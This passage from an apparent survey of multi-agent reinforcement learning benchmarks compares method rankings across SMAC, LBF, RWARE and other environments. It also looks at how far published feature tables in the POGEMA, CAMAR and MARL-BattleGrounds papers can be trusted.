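The number of games makes the result look more precise than it is. The scenarios always start from the same position, and neither the rules nor the scripted opponents involve chance. QMIX, PQN with VDN and the three scripted teams don't act at random either, so each of them played the same game 256 times in every scenario. All 23 wins came from the other four teams, which still won only 0.3% of their 8,192 games, so the conclusion stands.

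A failed scenario doesn't show on its own which skill a team lacks, although Hawili and colleagues write that it does. Every scenario requires at least four skills at once, including predicting teammates and opponents. The teams had also never practised such positions, and Overcooked agents did badly in states they hadn't met in training. Training a team on similar positions, but not these eight, would help to show whether it fails because the positions are unfamiliar or because it lacks a skill.

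The fixed starts also mean that a recorded sequence of moves can solve each scenario, just as a fixed plan can win on some SMAC maps. A solution is therefore evidence of skill only if the team has never trained on the scenario, and the official rules forbid such training.

### A language-model team

In another test, Hawili and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to control the team. They called it separately for each agent at each step, giving it the rules, what the agent could see and a list of the agent's legal actions.

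It played ten games against each of the nine entrants, losing 77 and drawing 13. It also won none of its 2,048 games in the endgame scenarios. In the 90 games against entrants, 99.97% of its replies were legal, so it had no trouble with the format. But about 95% of the legal replies contained no attack, and the team made a total of five kills in those games.

The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and gave it no memory of earlier turns. They rightly conclude only that the benchmark can test language-model teams. Much larger models do better on other benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched trained teams on ALEM.

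### Software tests and simulator versions

POGEMA's feature table has a column for "Tests & CI". A software test runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the correct one. For example, a test might check that a collision between two agents has the same outcome regardless of the order in which the program lists them. Without that test, a bug that lets the first agent on the list win every contested position might go unnoticed, and a method could learn to exploit it. Continuous integration (CI) runs all the tests whenever someone changes the code.

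MARL-BattleGrounds has 9,583 tests, of which 1,269 check the game itself. Most of the others check tools, such as the learning methods that come with the benchmark. Testing these methods matters for scores too, since a bug in an older method makes a new one look better.

Tests protect against accidental changes, but developers can also change a game on purpose. SMAC runs on StarCraft II, a commercial game that its publisher updates. WhiRL, the laboratory behind the benchmark, warns users of its public code, *SMAC*, to watch the game version, because the results in the original SMAC paper come from version 4.6.2, not 4.10.

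*Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls StarCraft II version 4.10 easier than 4.6.2. It uses 4.6.2 and reruns the older methods on that version, which is the safe way to compare them. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* also uses 4.6.2, because SMAC's difficulty ratings refer to it. The paper says the ranking of methods should not change much on 4.10, but it doesn't test this. *AIR* still used 4.6.2 in 2024.

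Copying a baseline's score from a paper that used a different version of StarCraft II can create a lead that doesn't exist, even if methods rank the same on both versions. For example, if a new method wins 85% of its games on version 4.10, and QMIX won 80% on version 4.6.2 in an older paper, the new method may be no better than QMIX.

Re-implementations raise the same problem. SMAX's enemies behave differently from SMAC's, which makes some maps easier or harder. Sohail (2022) built SMAC-lite, a much faster substitute for the 5m_vs_6m map, and found comparable performance. This result supports using it in place of that map, but not the whole benchmark.

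### PettingZoo and BenchMARL

Shared software can remove some of these differences. PettingZoo, which Terry, Black and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives multi-agent environments a common interface, meaning a fixed set of commands that learning programs use to communicate with them. One command starts an episode, and another sends the agents' actions and returns new observations and rewards. PettingZoo handles games where agents take turns, such as Hanabi, and games where they act at once, such as MPE. JaxMARL's interface is similar.

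BenchMARL is a training library from the developers of VMAS, a simulator for teams of robots. It lets researchers run the same implementations of several methods on different environments. If two papers both use its version of MAPPO, their scores are less likely to differ because of the MAPPO code.

Papers that use the same interface can still test different tasks. For example, two papers can both run PettingZoo's Simple Spread with different numbers of agents or episode lengths. Castro describes a case from Atari, where several popular libraries offer the same games through similar interfaces. In games with several lives, two of these libraries end the training episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others don't. Castro found that this setting alone can change DQN's scores considerably.

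Researchers using BenchMARL still choose the scenarios, the training budget, the number of runs and how much to tune each method, so the library alone doesn't make a comparison fair. If a paper names the library but not the version and settings, readers can't tell whether its scores are comparable with those in other papers.

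## Do methods keep their ranking from one benchmark to another?

Two large comparisons, from 2021 and 2025, show that the best method on one benchmark is often not the best on the others. Both rely heavily on Level-Based Foraging (LBF) and the robot warehouse RWARE, which demand different skills than SMAC does. This is a problem because about half of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues checked tested their methods on only one environment.

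### Foraging and fetching shelves

In LBF, agents search a grid for randomly placed food, and the levels of the agents loading a piece must add up to at least its level. For example, agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect a level 3 food only if both stand next to it and load at the same step. In the strictest scenarios, every piece requires the whole team. A team that collects all the food gets a return of 1.

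The agents get no reward until they have found the food and loaded it together. If agents choose at random among six actions (wait, four moves and load), two agents already standing next to the food will both load in one step out of 36 on average. For four agents, it is one step out of 1,296.

RWARE's rewards are even rarer, because the team earns nothing until a robot completes a delivery. A robot can make a delivery alone, so teamwork matters mostly in the aisles, where robots can block one another. In both comparisons, every robot gets the reward for every delivery.

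Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, suggest measuring these problems directly, for example by counting failed attempts to load in LBF and cancelled movements in RWARE. They found that teams with nearly identical returns can differ a lot on these measures, so two methods with the same score may have learned different behaviour.

### Nine methods on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compares three classes of method. The independent learners are IQL, IPPO and IA2C, an older relative of IPPO that uses each batch of games for only one update. The methods with a central critic are MAPPO, MADDPG, COMA and MAA2C, which is IA2C with a critic that sees the whole state. The value decomposition methods are VDN and QMIX, which combine the agents' Q-values into a team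 value.

The 25 tasks were six small matrix games, four MPE tasks, five SMAC maps, seven LBF scenarios with two to four agents, and three RWARE scenarios with two or four robots. The researchers tuned every method on one task per environment, with three runs per setting, and used the best settings for all the tasks in that environment. The final results come from five runs per method on each task. On-policy methods trained for ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, such as 40 million versus 4 million on RWARE.

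These are the returns on one task from each of the four larger environments:

| Method | Class | SMAC, MMM2 | MPE, predator-prey | LBF, 15×15, 4 agents, 5 foods | RWARE, smallest floor, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Independent | 13.7 | 22.2 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| IA2C | Independent | 10.7 | 17.4 | 0.93 | 26.3 |
| IPPO | Independent | 11.4 | 19.4 | 0.67 | 31.8 |
| MADDPG | Central critic | 4.0 | 12.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
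| COMA | Central critic | 7.0 | 8.7 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| MAA2C | Central critic | 10.4 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 32.5 |
| MAPPO | Central critic | 17.8 | 18.5 | 0.70 | 49.4 |
| VDN | Value decomposition | 18.5 | 24.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | Value decomposition | 18.4 | 31.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Value decomposition did best on MMM2 and predator-prey, but two such methods, VDN and QMIX, learned almost nothing on RWARE. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that these methods need fairly frequent rewards to work out each agent's share of the team value. They also wrote that VDN and QMIX matched or beat every other method on most tasks outside RWARE. In LBF, that held in only two of the seven scenarios, and both methods were far behind on the largest grids.

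MAPPO had the highest returns on all three RWARE scenarios, while MAA2C and IA2C did best on the larger LBF grids. A central critic helped most when robots got in each other's way. With four robots on the smallest floor, MAA2C, which has a central critic, scored 32.5, and IA2C, which doesn't, scored 26.3. With two robots, which rarely block each other, they scored 8.4 and 8.2. The independent learners were often competitive, and IQL had the highest return on SMAC's 3s_vs_5z.

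### Eleven methods without an enemy

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether methods that do well on SMAC and Google Research Football also do well on tasks without an opposing team. They tested QMIX, QPLEX, MAA2C, MAPPO and COMA alongside six newer methods:

- **HAPPO** is a relative of MAPPO in which the agents update one after another, each with its own network.
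- **MAT-DEC** uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.
- **EMC** adds a reward for curiosity to QPLEX.
- **MASER** adds subgoals, which it picks from stored experience, to QMIX.
- **EOI** adds a reward to MAA2C for agents that behave differently from one another.
- **CDS** also rewards differences, on top of QPLEX, but lets agents share useful experience.

The 21 tasks came from six sources: seven harder LBF scenarios with up to eight agents, three RWARE scenarios in "hard" mode (with half as many shelves on request), MPE's Simple Spread with four, five and eight agents, three Overcooked kitchens, three image-based PettingZoo games, and two sizes of Pressure Plate. In Pressure Plate, agents open a series of locked rooms by standing on the right plates.

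On each task, all methods trained for the same number of steps, from 5 million on the image-based games to 100 million on two of the kitchens. The researchers used the original authors' settings for the newer methods and QPLEX, and a software library's defaults for the others, without tuning any of them.

This table has one task from each source. Returns are higher for better teams, including the negative ones.

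| Method | LBF, 20×20, 5 agents | RWARE, hard, 4 robots | Spread, 8 agents | Cooperative Pong | Cramped Room | Pressure Plate, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.01 | 0.0 | −6,414 | 199.6 | 0 | −211 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 11.7 | −13,260 | 197.8 | 87 | −652 |
| MAA2C | 0.78 | 6.9 | −5,962 | −0.3 | 287 | −282 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.1 | −5,926 | 13.2 | 280 | −136 |
| HAPPO | 0.00 | 24.1 | −6,941 | 25.6 | 0 | −259 |
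| MAT-DEC | 0.29 | 27.9 | −6,843 | 200.0 | 0 | −877 |
| COMA | 0.03 | 0.0 | −6,249 | 1.1 | 0 | −4,392 |
| EOI | 0.03 | 12.1 | −13,211 | −1.6 | 280 | −3,051 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.0 | −6,243 | 104.3 | 0 | −88 |
| EMC | 0.01 | 0.0 | −6,219 | 196.5 | 0 | −4,518 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.4 | −6,251 | 197.1 | 187 | −1,926 |

Nine of the eleven methods had the highest score on at least one of the 21 tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues name QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS as the most consistent. EOI, EMC and MASER, which had led on SMAC or football, fell behind on most tasks, including ones with rare rewards, where their extra exploration should help most. The researchers attribute the results of EMC and MASER to their use of Q-values to decide what to explore. Agents that rarely get a reward have poor Q-values, so they explore the wrong places.

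HAPPO and MAT-DEC were among the best on RWARE but poor on LBF and Overcooked. MAT-DEC is the decentralised version of MAT. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) reported that MAT beat MAPPO and HAPPO on SMAC and football.

The 2025 results conflict less with two findings from 2021 than they seem to. MAPPO no longer leads on RWARE, but the methods that overtook it were not in the older study. The four methods in both studies ranked in the same order (MAPPO, MAA2C, COMA, QMIX) on all three RWARE scenarios in both years. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that value decomposition can work with rare rewards, as QPLEX did on RWARE and QMIX did on some small LBF grids, but QMIX again learned nothing on RWARE.

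In the 2025 comparison, no method learned anything useful in Overcooked's Coordination Ring, which the researchers list as an open challenge. But ordinary self-play agents scored 214 there in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2025 comparison rewarded only finished orders, while researchers often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot.

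### StarCraft against opponents that learn

Many methods beat SMAC's built-in opponent almost every time, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *StarCraft+*, Li and colleagues replaced that opponent with other learned teams. Their experiments include five value-based methods (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, IQL and QTRAN) and three policy-based ones (DOP, FOP and COMA), with five runs each.

In the paired mode, two methods learn at the same time by fighting each other for 10 million steps. A method's score is its average win rate against all eight methods, including itself. Across seven maps with equal armies, DOP led for most of training on four and QMIX on two. The two were about level on small maps such as 8m, but DOP led clearly on MMM and 25m.

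In the mixed mode, the opponent in each battle is one of nine fixed teams, made up of the eight trained teams and the built-in AI. DOP came first again, with a win rate of about 80% after 2 million steps. FOP had beaten most of the value-based methods on 3s5z and 1c3s5z in the paired mode, but in the mixed mode it fell behind even QTRAN. The mixed mode also had three more maps and a fifth as much training, so the change of opponents may not be the only reason for FOP's drop.

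Results on the 5m_vs_6m map show how weak SMAC's built-in AI is. QMIX and MAPPO win most of their games against it on this map. When COMA controlled the six Marines instead and also learned, every method with five Marines lost almost every game. The extra Marine was enough for COMA to win, though it was the weakest method in the paired mode.

These results don't include MAPPO or IPPO, so they don't show how DOP compares with the strongest recent methods. Teams trained against learned opponents were more versatile and usually beat teams trained only against the built-in AI.

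### A reversal inside POGEMA

Rankings can change even within one benchmark. Among the five general MARL methods on POGEMA, MAMBA did best on ordinary pathfinding, while QPLEX did best on the lifelong version. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute MAMBA's lead to its communication. They also note that the agents' input was designed for lifelong pathfinding, which may have helped the other methods on that version.

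Results on the single-agent test, which is the same for both versions, suggest that training matters as much as the task. MAMBA needed 416 steps in both versions, fewer than QPLEX agents trained on ordinary pathfinding (795) but more than those trained on the lifelong version (181). The reversal also depends on the measure. On the ordinary Puzzles maps, QPLEX solved more instances than MAMBA (51% against 40%), but MAMBA had a lower sum-of-costs.

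### What could cause a ranking to change

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a method can look strong because of the map, the number of agents, the reward, an implementation detail or the random seed. The two comparisons can rule out some of these causes for particular reversals, but not for every reversal.

Chance results from too few runs are unlikely to explain the reversal between MAPPO and MAA2C. MAPPO scored higher on all six RWARE scenarios in the two studies, while MAA2C scored higher on 12 of the 14 LBF scenarios and tied on the other two. If the methods were equally good and each win were luck, MAPPO would win all six RWARE scenarios only once in 64 times, and MAA2C would win all 12 untied LBF scenarios only once in 4,096.

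Many other differences are less certain. The 2025 paper describes its scores as averages over five runs with 75% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%, but some entries don't fit that description. QPLEX scored 86.67 ± 122.57 in Cramped Room, which is exactly the mean and standard deviation of three runs that scored 0, 0 and 260. QMIX's 300 ± 300 in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen fits two runs that scored 0 and 600. MAT-DEC's leading score on RWARE, 27.85 ± 19.71, fits two runs at about 42 and one at zero. If so, MAT-DEC's place in the ranking depends on whether one more run succeeds.

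Unequal tuning is an unlikely cause of the differences in the 2021 study, which ran the same kind of search for every method in each environment. It remains a possible cause in the 2025 study, which ran the newer methods with settings that their authors had chosen on other benchmarks, mostly SMAC. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but tuning can have a large effect. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that tuning QMIX separately for each SMAC map raised its win rate from 0% to 100% on corridor and from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence of how EMC or MASER performs off the shelf, but weaker evidence of how well the methods could perform with tuning.

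Longer training would probably not have helped QMIX on RWARE. It failed after 4 million steps in 2021 and again after 40 million in 2025, though the later scenarios were also harder. On large LBF grids, QMIX stayed far behind MAA2C even when both trained for 10 million steps. Training length could still matter for other methods, as it did in MARL-BattleGrounds, where the learned teams overtook the scripted ones only with longer training.

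Methods that train for the same number of steps can also need very different amounts of computing time. On RWARE, EMC took 19 days on average and MAA2C took nine hours, so EMC would have looked even worse under a fixed time limit.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested every method with and without parameter sharing, in which agents use the same network. Sharing raised the average return everywhere except in the matrix games, and it helped most where rewards were rare. This could partly explain why HAPPO scored zero on six of the seven LBF scenarios in the 2025 study, where it was the only method without sharing. That study didn't test HAPPO with sharing.

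One of the matrix games shows that sharing can also hurt. In each of 25 rounds, two agents each pick one of three actions. They get 10 if one picks the first action and the other the third, 2 if both pick the second, −25 if both pick the first or both the third, and 0 otherwise. With sharing, all nine methods learned the safe choice, the second action, and scored about 50. An appendix to the 2020 preprint *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* reports that without sharing, MAA2C averaged 126 and MAPPO 88. The best possible score is 250, so these averages are consistent with two of MAA2C's five runs and one of MAPPO's five finding the best solution.

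The clearest evidence that the task itself affects the ranking comes from changing one feature and keeping the rest. On Simple Spread, QPLEX was the best of the eleven methods with four agents and the worst with eight. The training length and settings were the same, so the number of agents is the most likely cause, although settings that suit four agents may not suit eight. In Coopetition-Gym, the leading method often changed when Pant and Yu changed only the reward.

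LBF and RWARE differ in too many ways to support a similar conclusion. MAPPO may do better on RWARE because of the longer sequences of actions, the narrower view or the crowded aisles, and neither study separates these possible causes. Running both methods on one warehouse with different view sizes, and then with wider aisles, would help distinguish the effects of view size and crowding.

Some apparent changes in ranking happen because a task is too easy to separate the methods. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) compared MAPPO, MAT and a new method called MAM, with 40 tuning trials per task and ten runs each. All three scored a perfect 1.000 on a small LBF scenario and did not differ significantly on SMAX's 3s5z. On RWARE with two robots, MAPPO scored 10.6, MAT 17.3 and MAM 17.8. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline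 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) still described LBF and SMAX as considerably easier than RWARE.

### How many benchmarks a general claim needs

Suppose a new method beats MAPPO on only half of all environments. If researchers test it on three environments chosen at random, it will win on all three 12.5% of the time. With five environments, the chance falls to about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a claim that a method is "generally better" therefore needs about five wins out of five. If the method may lose once, the claim needs about seven wins out of eight, because the chance of winning at least seven is about 3.5%.

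These have to be different environments. The 14 SMAC maps share one simulator, one kind of battle and one opponent, so winning on all of them is closer to one result than to 14. Because researchers don't choose environments at random, they should deliberately cover different kinds of difficulty. A reasonable set would include battles with random starts (SMACv2), long searches for rare rewards (RWARE or large LBF grids), crowded navigation (POGEMA), information that only a teammate has (OvercookedV2) and agents with different bodies or roles (Multi-Agent MuJoCo). At least one should come in several team sizes, since team size can matter a lot, as it did for QPLEX on Simple Spread. Every method also needs the same tuning budget in each environment.

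To support a narrower claim, such as that a method explores better when rewards are rare, researchers could use only LBF, RWARE, Pressure Plate, Box Pushing (where two agents have to push a large box together) and Capture Target (where all agents have to reach a flickering target at the same time). Papadopoulos and colleagues have released software that runs all five.

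## How far can published feature tables be trusted?

A researcher who wants to test a method on several kinds of environment can look for them in a feature table. Many of the marks in these tables are right, but some are wrong, and others depend on a definition that the reader can't see. The papers on POGEMA, CAMAR and MARL-BattleGrounds contain three large tables:

| Paper | Other environments | Features | Marks for the authors' own environment | Explanation of the marks |
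|---|---|---|---|---|
| POGEMA (ICLR 2025) | 27 | 12 | A tick in all 11 tick-or-cross columns | A short definition of most columns |
| CAMAR (AAAI 2026) | 11 | 12 | 12 ticks | Definitions only in a longer online version |
| MARL-BattleGrounds (October 2026) | 16 | 22 | 22 ticks | A rule for every row, and sources for the marks of the other 16 environments |

The authors' own environment gets full marks in all three tables. The first POGEMA paper, by Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), also has a small table, which compares POGEMA only with MAgent and Flatland.

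### Where two tables overlap

The POGEMA and CAMAR papers have two authors in common, so their tables should agree well. Both tables include SMAC, SMACv2, SMAX and two versions of MPE, and both have columns for partial observability, Python code, speed, procedural generation, generalisation, evaluation protocols and software tests. That gives 35 pairs of marks to compare.

The marks agree in 26 pairs and contradict each other in seven. The other two pairs concern the speed of MPE. Pshenitsyn and colleagues give it both a tick and a cross, noting that MPE slows down with many agents and obstacles.

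Four of the seven contradictions are about whether an environment requires generalisation. Skrynnik and colleagues mark all five environments with a cross, while Pshenitsyn and colleagues tick all but SMAC. Two more are about evaluation protocols, and the last is about software tests for the original MPE.

Two tables can also agree and both be wrong. Both papers' tables mark SMACv2 as lacking procedural generation, which is the main feature Ellis and colleagues added to SMAC.

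### Ten marks checked

The next table compares disputed or surprising marks with descriptions and measurements of the environments. A dash means the CAMAR table doesn't include the environment.

| Environment | Feature | POGEMA papers | CAMAR paper | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2 | Procedural generation | Cross | Cross | Each episode has newly drawn teams and start positions | Both wrong |
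| Level-Based Foraging | Procedural generation | Cross | – | Each episode has food in new random places | Wrong by the POGEMA paper's definition |
| SMAC | Evaluation protocol | Tick | Cross | There is a usual test routine, but no required set of maps | Depends on the definition |
| Flatland | Partial observability | Blank in 2022, tick in 2025 | – | Planners see everything, learning agents usually don't | Both defensible |
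| Google Research Football | Partial observability | Tick | – | Ellis and colleagues describe its multi-agent setting as fully observable | Doubtful |
| RWARE | More than 10,000 steps per second | Tick | Cross | The JAX version reaches 1.4 million with four robots | Cross wrong for the JAX version |
| MAgent | More than 1,000 agents | Cross | – | The largest supplied scenario has 495 agents | Right for the scenarios, unclear for the engine |
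| Overcooked (JAX) | More than 1,000 agents | Tick | – | The standard kitchens have two cooks | Wrong |
| SMAX | More than 1,000 agents (POGEMA) or 500 (CAMAR) | Tick | Cross | Timings go up to 128 agents | Can't both be right |
| MPE | More than 1,000 agents (POGEMA) or 500 (CAMAR) | Cross | Tick | The text of the CAMAR paper describes MPE as unable to scale to many agents | Tick contradicts the paper's own text |

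These are the marks most likely to be wrong, so the table doesn't show how common errors are overall.

### Criteria without a fixed meaning

The POGEMA paper uses "procedural generation" to mean creating instances by algorithm. SMACv2 does this when it draws new teams and positions, and Level-Based Foraging does it when it scatters food. On a 15 by 15 grid, five pieces of food can be arranged in hundreds of millions of ways.

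The crosses make sense only if procedural generation requires new terrain in each instance. SMACv2's battlefield and the foraging grid stay the same, and only what is placed on them changes. But by that standard, POGEMA's own Warehouse test set isn't procedurally generated either, because it is one map with 128 random draws of start and goal positions.

The POGEMA paper uses "evaluation protocol" in at least two senses. In the main text, it means software that measures and visualises results. A tick for SMAC is reasonable in that sense, because SMAC reports win rates and Hawili and colleagues give it full marks for its replay viewer. But in an appendix, Skrynnik and colleagues use the phrase to mean rules about training budgets, numbers of runs and averaging. They list the lack of such a protocol as one of SMAC's drawbacks and point to the one that Gorsane and colleagues proposed.

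The longer version of the CAMAR paper has a similar contradiction about SMACv2. In the main text, Pshenitsyn and colleagues name SMACv2 as an example of a benchmark with an evaluation protocol, but they report in both their table and appendix that it has none.

The "Requires generalization" feature is the hardest to interpret. Pshenitsyn and colleagues define it in the longer version of their paper as having separate tasks for training and testing. They give RWARE a tick, yet write in their appendix that its agents don't need to generalise across maps. The tick may refer to RWARE's random requests and starting positions.

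In the POGEMA table, Neural MMO and the grid-world engine Griddly have a tick for procedural generation and a cross for requiring generalisation, while Melting Pot and Overcooked have a cross for the first and a tick for the second. Melting Pot's tick presumably refers to unfamiliar partners, so the generalisation column seems to mix new maps with new partners.

Even "GPU support" is ambiguous. Pshenitsyn and colleagues give a tick to Gazebo, a robotics simulator, although according to their appendix it uses the GPU only for rendering and sensor images. The physics still runs on the CPU, so the GPU would do little to speed up the simulation itself. Hawili and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the simulator itself to run many games at once on an accelerator.

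### Thresholds

The threshold for a large environment is 1,000 agents in the POGEMA table and 500 in the CAMAR table, so an environment that holds 700 agents would correctly get a cross in the first and a tick in the second. SMAX has a tick in the POGEMA table and a cross in the CAMAR table. These marks can't both be correct if "agents" means the same thing in both papers, since any environment that can hold 1,000 agents can hold 500.

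Skrynnik and colleagues may have counted agents across parallel copies of the game for both SMAX and the JAX version of Overcooked. But MPE and MABrax are marked with a cross, even though they come from the same JAX collection and can also run in thousands of copies. No single rule seems to explain all four marks.

A speed threshold means little without the number of agents. Pshenitsyn and colleagues timed CAMAR and several other simulators at six team sizes. These are three of the sizes, in environment steps per second:

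| Environment | 4 agents | 32 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAR | 338,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| RWARE (JAX) | 1.4 million | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| SMAX | 800,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| MPE with 2 obstacles | 600,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 |
| MPE with 1,120 obstacles | 11,800 | 11,100 | 7,700 |

The JAX version of RWARE ran at well above 10,000 steps per second at every size, but it has a cross for speed in the same paper's feature table.

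CAMAR's speed roughly halves each time the number of agents doubles. If this trend continues, it would run at about 6,500 steps per second with 256 agents. CAMAR has ticks for both more than 500 agents and more than 10,000 steps per second, but it probably can't do both at once. A researcher who needs 500 agents and reads the two ticks together would expect a much faster simulator.

### Several programs with one name

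RWARE exists in at least three versions. The longer CAMAR table lists the original, a JAX version from the Jumanji collection, and a version from PufferLib, a library for fast simulation. Only the PufferLib version has ticks for speed and for more than 500 agents. Skrynnik and colleagues give the original a tick for speed and describe it as fast without special hardware, while Pshenitsyn and colleagues give it a cross. The timings above are for a JAX version, so they don't show whether the original is fast.

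Differences between versions may also explain the contradiction about MPE's software tests. Hawili and colleagues list an original release from OpenAI and a newer package maintained by the Farama Foundation, and one could have tests that the other lacks.

Sometimes a new version of a benchmark changes the task. Overcooked has a cross for partial observability in the POGEMA table because both cooks see the whole kitchen. The cross is correct, but it would be wrong for OvercookedV2, which hides the recipe from some cooks.

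### The task and what agents use

Both the POGEMA and CAMAR tables have a tick for SMAC under partial observability. The tick describes the task correctly, although open-loop agents can win on many of the maps.

Flatland's entry for partial observability changed for a related reason. In 2022, Skrynnik and colleagues left the cell blank and described the environment as focused on full observability. In 2025, they ticked it. The blank refers to the scheduling problem, while the tick refers to the partial view that learning agents usually receive.

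POGEMA's own tick in the feature table describes its basic observation. In the published comparison, most learned methods also received guidance based on the obstacle map, which a researcher who wants to test exploration would have to leave out.

Determining whether a task needs observations or memory requires an experiment. A more useful column would report the result of such an experiment, for example whether agents still win without their observations. So far, only a few benchmarks have these results.

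### Who chooses the columns

People usually build a new environment because the existing ones lack something, and the columns of their feature table often list what was missing. This isn't dishonest, but the number of ticks then mostly measures how closely an environment resembles the new one.

How complete a benchmark looks in a feature table depends on which features the table lists. POGEMA has a tick in every column of its own table, but the CAMAR table gives it crosses in four of twelve columns, for continuous observations, continuous actions, GPU support, and agents with different bodies or abilities. POGEMA's own table has no columns for these features.

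The same fact can count for an environment in one table and against it in another. SMAX is written in JAX and runs on GPUs. Skrynnik and colleagues give it a cross for "hardware-agnostic setup" because fast JAX simulators need modern hardware. Pshenitsyn and colleagues give it a tick for GPU support, and Hawili and colleagues give it one for having a simulator that runs on accelerators.

The MARL-BattleGrounds table has no rows for procedural generation, continuous actions or the number of agents. The environment would get a cross for all three, because it has 52 hand-made maps, a fixed set of moves and at most ten agents. But it is the only environment with full marks in six of the 22 rows, including those for held-out maps and an interface for language models. In the row on mixed teams, full marks require that learned agents, scripts, language models, hybrids and people can each fill any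 place in a team, and all 16 other environments get "partial".

Hawili and colleagues were also more generous to their own environment in two rows, which they openly mark as commitments. Under their rules, a tournament must be running by September 2026, and trained agents must be available for download on the day of the check. Their tournament starts in January 2027, and they plan to release the agents when a venue accepts the paper. A competitor in the same position would have got a cross in both rows. A third mark, for tools that test agents with unfamiliar partners, also depends on those downloads and should be "partial" until the agents are released.

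### What the tables are good for

A feature table is a quick way to find environments. Someone looking for a train simulator or a benchmark with hundreds of agents can get a shortlist from the POGEMA table, and a wrong mark does little harm if they check it before choosing. Marks for programming language or one-command installation are easy to verify.

The MARL-BattleGrounds table is much easier to check than the other two. Its appendix gives the rule for each mark and lists the releases that Hawili and colleagues graded. A separate file gives a reason for each of the 352 marks for the other 16 environments, along with a quotation or a record of a search. A program found 917 of 920 quotations in their sources, and the researchers checked the other three by hand.

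For example, the row on healing and similar abilities covers healing, auras, crowd control and ultimates. An environment needs two of these for full marks and one for "partial". SMAC gets "partial", which fits because its Medivacs heal other units. A reader who disagrees can look up the evidence and dispute either the rule or its application.

The table also matches the paper's text, where Hawili and colleagues write that nine of the 16 environments have a replay viewer and six have released trained agents.

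Hawili and colleagues point out that finding a quotation shows only that the text exists, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the mark in the table. The people who made those judgements also built one of the environments being compared. The evidence file doesn't cover the column for their own environment, and readers can't check most of that column until the code is public.

### How to check one mark

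Suppose a researcher wants to train 64 robots in RWARE and needs at least 10,000 steps per second. The POGEMA table has a tick for speed and the CAMAR table has a cross. The researcher could settle the question like this:

1. **Identify the version.** Follow the table's citation or link to the exact program. Here the choice is between the original, the JAX version and the PufferLib version.
2. **Find the definition, including the unit and the threshold.** With 64 robots, 10,000 agent steps per second are only about 156 steps of the whole warehouse.
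3. **Look for the evidence in the environment's own paper, documentation or code**, or in a published measurement. Another feature table isn't independent evidence, since its authors may have copied the mark. For the JAX version, Pshenitsyn and colleagues measured about 300,000 environment steps per second with 64 robots.
4. **Compare the evidence with the planned use.** The scenario, the number of agents and the hardware should be similar. A speed measured on a graphics card says little about a laptop.
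5. **If the answer is still unclear, run a small test.** For speed, time a few thousand steps with random actions. For procedural generation, start several episodes with different random seeds and compare the maps, teams and starting positions. For partial observability, print what each agent receives and compare it with the full state.
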